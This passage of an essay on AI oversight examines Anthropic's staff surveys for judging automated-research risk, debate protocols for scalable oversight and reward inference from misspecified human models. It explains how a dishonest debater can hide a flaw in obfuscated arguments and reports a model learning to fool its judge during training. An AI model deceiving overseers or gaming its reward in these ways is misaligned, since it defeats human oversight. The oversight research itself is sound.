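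People who say yes may have misunderstood the question, as Anthropic believed the five in the later survey had. That is a reason to word the question better and ask again, but it doesn't explain why the rule should set the cut-off at half.

Greenblatt's comment concerned Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no cut-off in advance. It only expected that a model above the threshold would receive many yes answers from staff in most or all areas of the company. Five of the sixteen staff (31%) initially answered yes. That was below the earlier rule's limit of half but above the quarter that worried Greenblatt, so whether the result was reassuring depended on the cut-off. After the follow-up, those five answers no longer counted as yes.

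### Chance in a panel of sixteen

Suppose that the 16 respondents answer independently and that each says yes with probability $q$. The chance of at least $m$ yes answers is

$$P(X \ge m) = \sum_{k=m}^{16} \binom{16}{k} q^k (1-q)^{16-k}.$$

A majority, nine or more of the sixteen staff, says yes about 14% of the time when $q = 0.4$ and about 40% of the time when $q = 0.5$. The table gives the chance of reaching three possible cut-offs.

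| Chance that each person says yes | At least 4 of 16 | At least 8 of 16 | At least 9 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 25% | 60% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 93% | 28% | 14% |
| 50% | 99% | 60% | 40% |

The last two columns differ only in how they treat a tie. A company that acts when half the panel says yes needs eight yes answers, and one that waits for a majority needs nine. When staff are evenly divided, requiring the ninth yes lowers the chance of acting from 60% to 40%.

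A small panel can also miss a real majority by chance. If 60% of all staff would say yes, a panel of 16 still has a 14% chance of giving seven or fewer yes answers, a result that would pass under the rule for Opus 4.5.

The initial result for Opus 4.6 was well short of a majority, but it was imprecise. If the 16 were a random sample of a large technical staff, five yes answers would be compatible with 11% to 59% of the staff saying yes (a 95% confidence interval). Even a genuine zero out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% saying yes. Neither range allows for people misjudging the model.

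### Errors that colleagues share

The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently of one another. Colleagues at one company use the same tools, hear the same opinions about a model and read the same survey, so their mistakes are likely to be correlated.

Suppose a model has crossed the threshold and each respondent has a 70% chance of recognizing it. If their errors are independent, there is only a 2.6% chance that fewer than half of a panel of 16 will say yes. If there is also a 10% chance that nearly everyone makes the same mistake, perhaps because nobody has tried the model with good enough scaffolding, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 12%. Asking 160 people instead of 16 would almost eliminate the 2.6% chance, which comes from random error, but would not reduce the 10% chance of a systematic error.

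Survey statisticians describe the same problem with the correlation $\rho$ between two respondents' answers. A panel of $n$ people is then only as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, 16 colleagues are worth four independent respondents, and a thousand are worth just under five.

This is why a wider mix of respondents can help more than a larger number. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles, reasoning that its heaviest users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. But it also recognized that people need experience with a model to judge it, and the wider group may have had less. The change of panel therefore replaced one possible bias with another and made the two surveys hard to compare.

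### How wording moves the result

Everyone on a panel reads the same wording, so the wording's effect on their answers doesn't average out. METR saw the survey that Anthropic had sent its staff, which was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the stricter safety level associated with the threshold, and according to its opening line, the survey was a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about the capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing could lead staff to understate what the model could do, but rated it a minor issue.

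Nobody has measured how much the framing changed the answers, but a calculation shows that a small effect could change the result. Suppose people's estimates of the probability follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and anyone whose estimate is above 50% says yes. If the average estimate is just over 46%, then 40% of people say yes, and a panel of 16 has a 14% chance of a yes majority (nine or more). If different wording raised every estimate by just under four points, that chance would be 40%. If it raised them by just under eight points, the chance would be 72%. Few people could tell whether their own estimate of such an unusual event was accurate to within eight points.

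A fixed cut-off of 50% creates this sensitivity. If all 16 people raised their estimates from 49% to 51%, the number of yes answers would go from zero to 16. Recording the percentages would show a change of only two points. It would also distinguish a panel that sees a 49% chance from one that sees a 1% chance, and that difference matters far more than the two points for deciding what precautions to take.

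The word "modest" may have been especially important. The survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding and tools, but METR found that the *Risk Report* omitted the word, which slightly overstated the result. Anthropic reported that several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level research but would need scaffolding and tools that take significant effort to build. Such a respondent could answer no if asked about modest improvements but yes if asked about any improvements. In the code-speedup test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's speedup, from 190-fold to 427-fold.

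### How Anthropic has decided since

By April 2026, when Anthropic assessed its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, it had replaced the threshold. A model now crosses it if it can substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic still asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One of 18 respondents thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as had happened before, but it did not follow up this time.

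| Model | Respondents | Rule set in advance | Yes at first | Yes after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | Under half say yes, and median boost below 3× | 0 | No follow-up reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider mix of roles | None | 5 | 0, with one person not answering directly |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | None reported | 5 | No follow-up |

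The jump from zero to five doesn't by itself show that staff became more worried, because the question changed. For Opus 4.5 it was about the model as it stood, while for the later models it allowed for three months of improvements. If we count only people who thought a model could already do the job, the figures are zero, two and one.

For Mythos Preview, a judgment by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer became the main evidence, instead of the survey. The officer had talked to employees and observed their work, and concluded that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgment, but it published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model reran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement.

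Anthropic also began to track progress with an index that combines many test results into one score. The score had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. A doubling lies inside that range, so the choice of dividing point could have decided whether the threshold was met if Anthropic had used this figure alone. Only acceleration caused by AI counts towards the threshold, however, so Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It gave outside reviewers more detail but did not publish the specifics.

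A second survey asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it is unclear exactly what this means. One reading is that the company would do equally well without AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast. METR later suspected that the staff's estimates were too high.

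The decision was not very sensitive to the survey's productivity estimate. Anthropic estimated that the productivity boost would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Its conclusion was much more sensitive to how productivity translates into progress. In a simple model where progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19, so a fourfold boost speeds up progress by 30%. If the true power were 0.5, the same boost would double the pace of progress.

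Anthropic also concluded that its next two leading models did not cross the threshold. It judged Claude Mythos 5 well below its human engineers and Claude Opus 5 far from replacing its researchers.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reached the same verdict without another staff survey. It relied on daily use, the capability index, internal measures of research speed and a test called CoBench. In CoBench, a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades its answers against the causes the engineers found. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Scoring against known answers avoids much of the guesswork in the survey, but people still had to choose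 the 85% mark.

METR also tested Mythos 5.1 and concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR relied mainly on test scores and questionnaire answers from Anthropic, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and what it already knew about earlier models. If Anthropic's staff misjudged the model, part of that error could therefore have carried over into METR's assessment.

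By then, Anthropic had become less certain of its own assessment. In its August 2026 risk report, it rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because models had become too capable for its most concrete tests and partly because it saw early signs of possible acceleration. The disagreement continued after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's treatment of automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

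## A debate whose verdict depends on many uncertain sub-claims

Anthropic's staff could at least try a model on their own work before judging it, but some AI output, such as a large change to a company's software, is too long and complex for one person to judge as a whole. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate* as a way to oversee such work. One AI model defends an answer, a second attacks it, and a person decides which is right. The developer trains both models to win, hoping that being right is the best way to win.

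*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for the software change. The attacking model claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The defending model traces through the function, and the attacker disputes a single step, a call to a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly check which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

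Debates of this kind are *recursive*, meaning each claim splits into smaller claims, which split again. With $q$ sub-claims per claim and $d$ layers, there are $q^d$ questions at the bottom, or 100,000 for ten sub-claims and five layers. The debate follows a single path down, so the human judge answers only one of them. But the judge can find the flaw in a false argument this way only if the debaters follow a path that leads to it.

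### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into sub-claims so hard that nobody can tell which one is false, even though both sides know that at least one must be.

One example is a debate about whether a 600-digit number is prime. The number is the product of two random primes of about 300 digits each. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody has published an efficient way to find them. Alice, the first debater, nevertheless claims that the number is prime. If it were not, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

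Bob, the second debater, has run the test and knows that one of the ten claims is false, but would have to know roughly where the factor is to challenge the right one. If Bob challenges the claim about any other range, Alice wins because that claim is true. If Bob picks the right range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges, and Bob has to guess again. Reaching the factor would take about 300 correct guesses in a row. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so making the false argument takes no more skill than Bob has.

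Such arguments also arose in Barnes's work without anyone designing them. In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by giving up recursion. In their version, Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For the software change, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### Prover–estimator debate

The newer protocol keeps the recursion but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, now called the *prover*, still splits claims into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely the sub-claims are to be true, and Alice chooses which one to examine next. A debate has these steps:

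1. Alice answers the question with yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to Alice's answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. For example, Bob can say that exactly one of them is false.
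4. A computer draws a set of true-or-false answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim above. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim to examine, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that sub-claim.
6. After $d$ layers, a person answers the remaining question, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last probability was from that answer.

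With $k$ layers still to go, Alice's reward is

$$r_k = \frac{a\,(m-p)}{\rho^{k}}.$$

Here $p$ is Bob's earlier probability, and $a$ is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The value $m$ is 1 if the sub-claims make the claim true and 0 if they make it false. In the last round, $m$ is the person's answer. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. The number $\rho$ makes later rounds count for more.

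Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob first says that the conclusion is false, then that exactly one sub-claim is false and each has a 10% chance of being the one. These statements are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in step 4. If Alice then picks a sub-claim and says that Bob's 90% probability of it being true is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages to zero. She could gain on average only by knowing more than Bob about where the flaw is.

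Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can assign probabilities that she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, using computation comparable to hers. However, the bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim per step, so in practice each claim can have only a few sub-claims. The proof also uses the true answers to construct Bob, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find it.

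### How much a step can amplify doubt

Because Bob is allowed to express doubt, a dishonest Bob can cast doubt on a true conclusion by doubting each of its sub-claims a little. How well this works depends on how the conclusion relates to the sub-claims. A step is *ρ-stable* if, for every $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. (This $\rho$ is unrelated to the correlation between respondents in the previous section.) The step's amplification factor is then at most $\rho$, however the errors are correlated.

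Suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug find it effective, and 400 out of 600 do. About 100 of those 400, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If every study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the worst case is that the errors happen together, so that a quarter of the favorable studies are wrong 8% of the time and none are wrong otherwise. The conclusion then has an 8% chance of being wrong, four times the chance for each study, so $\rho = 4$. If the errors were independent, 100 of them would be practically impossible.

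A proof that needs all of its $q$ steps has $\rho = q$. The worst case is that the errors never coincide, because a single error breaks the proof. If each of ten steps has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have a 20% chance of being wrong, compared with about 18% if the errors are independent.

For a majority among many studies, a share $s$ of which is favorable, the same reasoning gives

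$$\rho = \frac{s}{s-\tfrac12}.$$

| Conclusion | What would reverse it | ρ | Most doubt possible if each sub-claim is 2% doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one claim on a list is true, and exactly one is | That one claim | 1 | 2% |
| Most studies agree, and all of them do | Half of the studies | 2 | 4% |
| Most studies agree, and two thirds of them do | A quarter of those in favor | 4 | 8% |
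| All ten steps of a proof are correct | Any one step | 10 | 20% |
| Most studies agree, and 55% of them do | One in eleven of those in favor | 11 | 22% |
| Most studies agree, and 50 out of 99 do | Any one of the 50 | 50 | 100% |

Computer scientists already had a name for this quantity, *fractional block sensitivity*. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing all of them together reverses the conclusion. Give every sensitive block $B$ a weight $w_B$ of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this rule allows:

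$$\max \sum_B w_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \ \text{ for every sub-claim } i.$$

Let $\varepsilon w_B$ be the probability that exactly the sub-claims in block $B$ are wrong. Each sub-claim is then wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the conclusion is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ times the total weight. The largest total weight is therefore the smallest $\rho$ for which the step is stable.

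An earlier version of the paper defined stability using *conditional* probabilities, the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to others, which left an error in its main theorem. The corrected version of July 2026 uses *marginal* probabilities, the overall chance that each sub-claim is true. The two can be very different. If exactly one of ten sub-claims is false, each has a 10% marginal chance of being the false one, but once you know that the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false. Only marginal probabilities carry over from one round of the debate to the next, so the definition has to use them. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

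### The cost of depth

The value of $\rho$ also determines how fast the rewards have to grow from round to round. Suppose a conclusion is true but Bob gives it a probability of only 60%, an error of 40 percentage points. With $\rho = 4$, Bob can stay consistent by being wrong by as little as 10 points on each sub-claim, and 2.5 points on each of the sub-claims below those. Because his error can shrink fourfold in every layer, the rewards have to grow fourfold each round to compensate.

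With three layers, the initial lie saves Bob $0.4/4^4$, or about 0.0016. Either Alice exposes it in a later round or the human judge does at the end, and Bob then loses at least $0.4/4^3$, or about 0.0063. Bob therefore does better by being honest.

But if the last round is worth 1, the first has to be worth very little. An Alice who is always right, and has stable arguments, can expect a total reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob. Against a good Bob, an Alice who is always wrong earns almost nothing, and one who is right 80% of the time earns at most about 80% of that amount. Training therefore has to work with a difference in reward of this size:

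| ρ | One layer | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 1/4,096 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their new protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful training signal. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob needs about $q^d$ debates to catch a single hidden flaw if he challenges sub-claims at random. The new protocol therefore needs far fewer debates when $\rho$ is far below $q$, but it saves none for a proof that needs every step, because $\rho$ then equals $q$.

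### True arguments that lose

Suppose the protocol is set up for $\rho = 4$, but Alice's only argument is a correct proof in two layers, each of which needs all ten of its steps. A dishonest Bob says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one of the ten steps is wrong, with a 10% chance for each. When Alice picks a step, Bob says there is a 10% chance that one of its ten parts is wrong, or 1% for each part. Bob's probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing until the human judge confirms that the last part is true. Bob had given that part a 99% chance of being true, so Alice earns 0.01. With a stable argument for a true conclusion, she would have earned at least 1/64, or about 0.016. With five such layers, she would earn only 4% of what a stable argument would have earned.

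An honest Bob facing a false proof with one hidden flaw would give the same probabilities, so the protocol cannot distinguish the two cases and treats both arguments as unproven. The theorem therefore needs stability only to guarantee that true arguments win. It guarantees that false arguments lose on average even without stability, so instability makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe.

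*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), relied on the protocol before the protocol itself was published. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The sketch considers an AI agent doing AI research in an isolated data center, where a few mistakes would be tolerable. It makes four main claims: that training has taught the models to play the debate game well, that playing it well means being right most of the time, that this stays true during use, and that the remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

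The second claim includes stability. UK AISI left the box for evidence of stability blank because it wasn't yet sure how to support the claim, and it listed "whether stability is a real problem" as an open question for experiments. As a fallback, it noted that the protocol would stay safe by returning no answer to an unstable question. But a developer who needs an answer would then have to use another method, possibly a less rigorous one.

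*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that makes the rejection explicit. Alice states which sub-claims are true, and Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. She would lose this way if she relied on 50 out of 99 studies, even if all 50 were sound.

If the argument passes, Bob picks a sub-claim at random to examine. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the studies favor the drug, when at most half do. Then she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the studies as favorable, which is at least a quarter of the ones she counted. If Bob picks at random from the ones she counted, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of landing on a lie. In general, the chance is at least $1/\rho$ per layer and at least $1/\rho^d$ over the whole debate, provided Bob picks with the right probabilities,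 which come from the same calculation as the sensitivity.

With $\rho = 4$ and three layers, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so about 190 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. If the designers raised $\rho$ to 10 to allow ten-step proofs, they would need about 3,000 debates.

Li and colleagues' protocol also has stronger guarantees. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. In prover–estimator debate, the guarantee against false answers holds only on average over many questions, and only if Bob has adapted to Alice's strategy.

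Li and colleagues also prove that sensitivity unavoidably raises the number of human answers needed when a protocol can use people only by asking them questions. Any such protocol that reliably gets the right answer needs on the order of $\rho^d$ human answers, even if Bob is honest and helps the judge. To need fewer, a protocol would have to exploit some structure in how people reach their judgments.

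The same limit applies without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how a person can verify a single AI model's work by spot-checking it, provided the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. The number of checks grows in proportion to one divided by that fraction, and if the result depends on every answer, the person has to check them all. The paper suggests making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people.

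### When the human answers are wrong

All of these theorems assume the human answers at the bottom are correct. If people are instead wrong about each bottom question with probability $\varepsilon$, the final conclusion can be wrong with probability up to $\rho^d\varepsilon$. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$ layers, keeping that bound below 5% requires people to be wrong less than 0.08% of the time. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out over many debates in training, but systematic errors would not.

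*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured one source of systematic error. In the study, 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, padding or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not the side was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an arbitrary manipulation would probably have a smaller effect. A detective story is also harder to judge than a bottom-level question should be. But if people were wrong about even 8.6% of bottom-level questions, the conclusion could be wrong 34% of the time after one step with $\rho = 4$, and nothing would be guaranteed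 after two steps.

Irving, then at UK AISI, suggested a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions (the meaning of $\varepsilon$ from here on), but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may pick any set of questions up to that share and change the human answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up under any such changes.

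Bob's set is too large to write down as a list. Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. For each question that comes up, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether to reject the human answer. The protocol also runs Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many answers. The drawback is that Cliff must work out a great deal before the debate begins.

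The protocol also needs a value for $\varepsilon$. A commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could measure it when many important questions have no known answers to compare with. One suggestion was to examine a sample of questions more thoroughly, for example by giving teams of experts more time, and see how often the ordinary answers turn out to be wrong. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the protocol stops being useful for the work at hand and then lower it slightly. The person who suggested this conceded that the resulting value would not be based on what is safe.

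It is also unclear which questions to count when measuring the share that people get wrong. One option is to count the questions people normally face. But debaters trained to win may steer towards very unusual questions, so even if people are wrong about only 1% of normal questions, most of the questions in a debate could come from that 1%. The other option is to count the questions that trained debaters actually ask. A developer can observe these directly, but would still have to assume that people rarely get them wrong.

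The commenter also showed that Bob's power to rewrite answers could be far too strong. Suppose the judge can say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob could rewrite the judge's answers to all of them and stay within the limit. Alice could then win only by proving the answer without the judge's help. This assumes that Bob chooses which answers to rewrite after seeing the question being debated, and the commenter wasn't sure that the analogy applied to human judges.

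Debate can also correct some of the errors that judges start with. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI advocate didn't improve it. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. But even these groups were wrong more than a third of the time, and under Irving's rule Alice could win almost no arguments if $\varepsilon$ were that large.

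### Which questions have stable arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect $\rho$ to be small when a conclusion rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and law. Software can be similar if Alice supplies enough tests that no single one is decisive. Mathematical proofs are the clearest unstable case, but the debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate only the rest.

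A topic can also have stable and unstable arguments, and Alice needs only one stable argument. For example, if the case for a drug rests on one trial, it fails if any essential part of that trial is flawed, but a case that rests on twenty trials can still hold if several of them are flawed.

Many safety questions are about whether something is absent, which is harder to show than its presence. Showing that a program contains a backdoor takes only one example, so the argument has $\rho = 1$. Showing that it contains none requires every part of the program to be clean, so splitting the program into a hundred parts gives $\rho = 100$. The same applies to a claim that a model has no dangerous capability. A developer could look for a different argument, such as one based on several independent searches of the whole program, each of which would probably have found a backdoor if there were one.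 If each search counts as one piece of evidence and the developer accepts the majority result, the argument is stable. But missing a backdoor that none of the search methods can detect would be a systematic error.

Experiments have only begun to test these ideas. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) was the first to train models with prover–estimator debate, using the version of the protocol from before the correction. Small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, debated reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and two stronger AI models took the place of the human judge. Training didn't work, as the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed its behavior. Sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In those cases the claim doesn't follow from the sub-claims, so there is no valid argument whose stability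 could be assessed.

Guan and Hou think that the rewards, though correct in theory, give this kind of training too little to learn from, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The tiny rewards in the first rounds make that plausible. But models this small could hardly split a claim sensibly, so the experiment is weak evidence of what much stronger models would do. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and planted no hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments.

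Simpler forms of debate have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell during training. When a second copy of the model criticized each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. This worked only with a limit on the length of the criticism. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favored.

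Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also found, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that debate helped on code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic attacked a whole solution and nobody split it into sub-claims. The results therefore support debate in general but don't show how often real arguments are stable.

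## Inferring what people want from a slightly wrong model of them

In the cases so far, people stated their judgments as votes, survey answers or verdicts. An AI system can also infer what people want from their behavior. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the system observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that would explain them. Engineers use it for goals that are easier to demonstrate than to write down, such as good driving.

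Suppose a person sets out for a good restaurant across town but stops at a mediocre café on the corner. They may prefer the café, or they may have overestimated the trouble of the trip, or undervalued the better meal because it was half an hour away. A robot that fetches this person's dinner should go to the café in the first case and to the restaurant in the other two, but the person's behavior looks the same in all three. To choose between these explanations, the robot needs an assumption about how people act on their goals, including the mistakes they make.

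Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual assumptions. The simplest is that people always choose the best action. A more forgiving one, *Boltzmann rationality*, is that they choose better actions more often:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda Q(a')}}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after action $a$, and $\lambda$ measures how reliably they pick the best action. With two options and $\lambda = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. A third assumption is that people balance reward against keeping their behavior varied. Real people fit none of these assumptions exactly, and Skalse and Abate think no model of behavior will be free of error. So it matters how wrong the inferred goal can be when the model is slightly wrong.

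### A nearly perfect model that infers the wrong goal

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. In both, $\theta$ is the unknown numbers in the reward function, such as how much a person values reaching a goal. The true value is $\theta^*$, and the system picks the value $\tilde\theta$ that makes the observed actions most probable under its assumed model of the person. They measure the error in that model by its KL divergence from the person's real behavior.

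The discouraging theorem concerns actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. Take any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any tolerance, however small. There is then a possible person whose behavior stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, but whose true reward is at least half the width of the possible range away from the inferred one. (The theorem gives a slightly larger constant, which can't hold when the inferred value lies in the middle of the range.)

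In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers earn more reward if $\theta$ is near 0, and high numbers earn more if it is near 1. The system assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, and this is exactly right unless $\theta$ is below 0.001. In that case, a tiny interval attracts the person a billion times more strongly than the model predicts. Say the interval is a trillionth wide and lies close to 1. The person still picks a number inside it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes them almost perfectly. But if the system observes only one choice and it falls in that interval, the system infers that $\theta$ is near 1 when it is really near 0, which is nearly the largest error possible.

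This result requires the quirk to fall exactly on the actions that the system happens to observe, but real people have their habits before anyone collects data on them. The data set is also very unlikely, since the person rarely picks anything in the interval. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and doubt that it would occur in practice.

### When the error stays small

The encouraging theorem bounds the error that the system makes on average over the data it might see:

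$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right].$$

On the right, $\pi^*$ is the person's actual behavior and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed behavior, both at the true reward. The average is over the situations $s$ that the person actually encounters. A more accurate model of the person gives a stronger guarantee.

The theorem requires behavior to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. This means that for any action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against $\theta$, must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least $c$, so it can have only one peak. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make that person switch to vanilla. The quirk in the number-picking example breaks the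 condition because the probability of one action jumps a billionfold when $\theta$ drops below 0.001.

With plenty of data, the bound is easy to derive. The system chooses $\tilde\theta$ over $\theta^*$ because $\tilde\theta$ makes the observed behavior more probable under the assumed model. Its advantage in average log-probability can't exceed the divergence on the right-hand side, because no model predicts a person's behavior better than the person's true probabilities do. Since $\tilde\theta$ is at the top of the curve, the curvature means that $\theta^*$, at distance $x$, is lower by at least $\frac{c}{2}x^2$. So $\frac{c}{2}x^2$ is at most the divergence. This version of the argument requires the curvature condition only for the assumed model, which the designer can check. Hong and colleagues also assume it for the person's real behavior.

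For a choice between two options, $\theta$ is the difference in their rewards, and $c$ is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option. If the model predicts that a person will pick the first option 70% of the time, but they really pick it 75% of the time, the inferred difference in reward is off by 0.25. If $p$ always lies between 10% and 90%, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.37. If $p$ can reach 1% or 99%, the bound rises to 1.12.

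The condition can fail in very simple tasks. In Hong and colleagues' example of a three-by-three grid, moving up from the center is the best choice if $\theta$ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Seeing someone move up is therefore evidence for both low and high values of $\theta$. The curve has two peaks, and a small change in the model could move the system's best guess from one to the other.

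Even where the condition holds, the guarantee can be too weak to use. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence when people misjudge how the world responds to their actions or discount the future too steeply. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but with very large multipliers. With five possible actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98 per step, an error of 0.01 in the person's beliefs about the world gives a bound of 750 on the divergence, which is far too large to be informative. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how small the resulting errors really are.

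### Tests with simulated and real players

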